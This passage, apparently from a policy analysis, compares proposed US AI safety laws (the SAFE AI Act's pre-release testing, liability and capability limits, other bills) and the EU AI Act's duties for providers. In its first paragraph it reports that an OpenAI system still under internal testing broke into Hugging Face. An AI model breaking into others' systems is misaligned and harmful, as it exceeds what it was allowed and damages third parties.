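The SAFE AI Act, now a discussion draft, goes furthest. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline in November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Testing before internal use matters because OpenAI was still testing the system that broke into Hugging Face, so a rule that applied only at release would have applied too late.

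The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. A victim like Hugging Face would then have a clearer route to compensation, and companies would have more reason to pay for safeguards that protect people who aren't their customers. Liability would still not be enough when the harm exceeds what the company can pay.

For that kind of harm, the draft has safety standards and a power that the other two proposals lack. The government could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require people to keep overseeing the work, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Such a limit could apply to every American developer at once, so none would lose customers to an American rival by slowing down, though foreign developers would still be free to continue.

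The table shows which measures each policy mainly encourages.

| Policy | Status in early December 2026 | Measures it mainly encourages |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary, with deadlines | Those that save the company money or avoid its own losses |
| Incident reporting | Declared mandatory, no stated penalties | Those that avoid the company's own losses |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Those that avoid the company's own losses, plus some that mainly protect others |
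| MONITOR Act | Bill | Those that mainly protect others, if needed for approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Those that mainly protect others, including delay |

The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is its timing. The Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the act in early 2027, they would begin in the second half of 2028. The companies may release several generations of models during those 18 months. The draft also has only one Republican supporter so far.

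None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. That is a large change from June, when a draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte would have blocked state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States can therefore still act as a backstop, though a company may have to follow several sets of rules.

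American proposals have concentrated on the companies that build the most powerful models. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) describes a June draft that did not directly cover most deployers. In Laufer's model, a standard for providers alone improves safety, though less than a standard for both providers and deployers, and it avoids the backfire that comes from regulating only deployers. Customers and courts would have to make up the difference, and they are better at this when a chatbot gives bad legal advice than when the harm falls on strangers.

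### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act already binds both providers and deployers. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of such models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Under the timetable that lawmakers adopted in 2024, these duties began in August 2025, and from August 2026 the European Commission could fine providers for breaking them.

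These duties can require measures that mainly protect people outside the company, which the White House accord largely leaves to the companies' goodwill. Providers can follow an approved code of practice to show that they comply. Regulators can update a code more easily than a law, so a provider is less likely to be stuck with an outdated safeguard. But the code has to be demanding, because a provider that can comply by following a weak one has little reason to do more.
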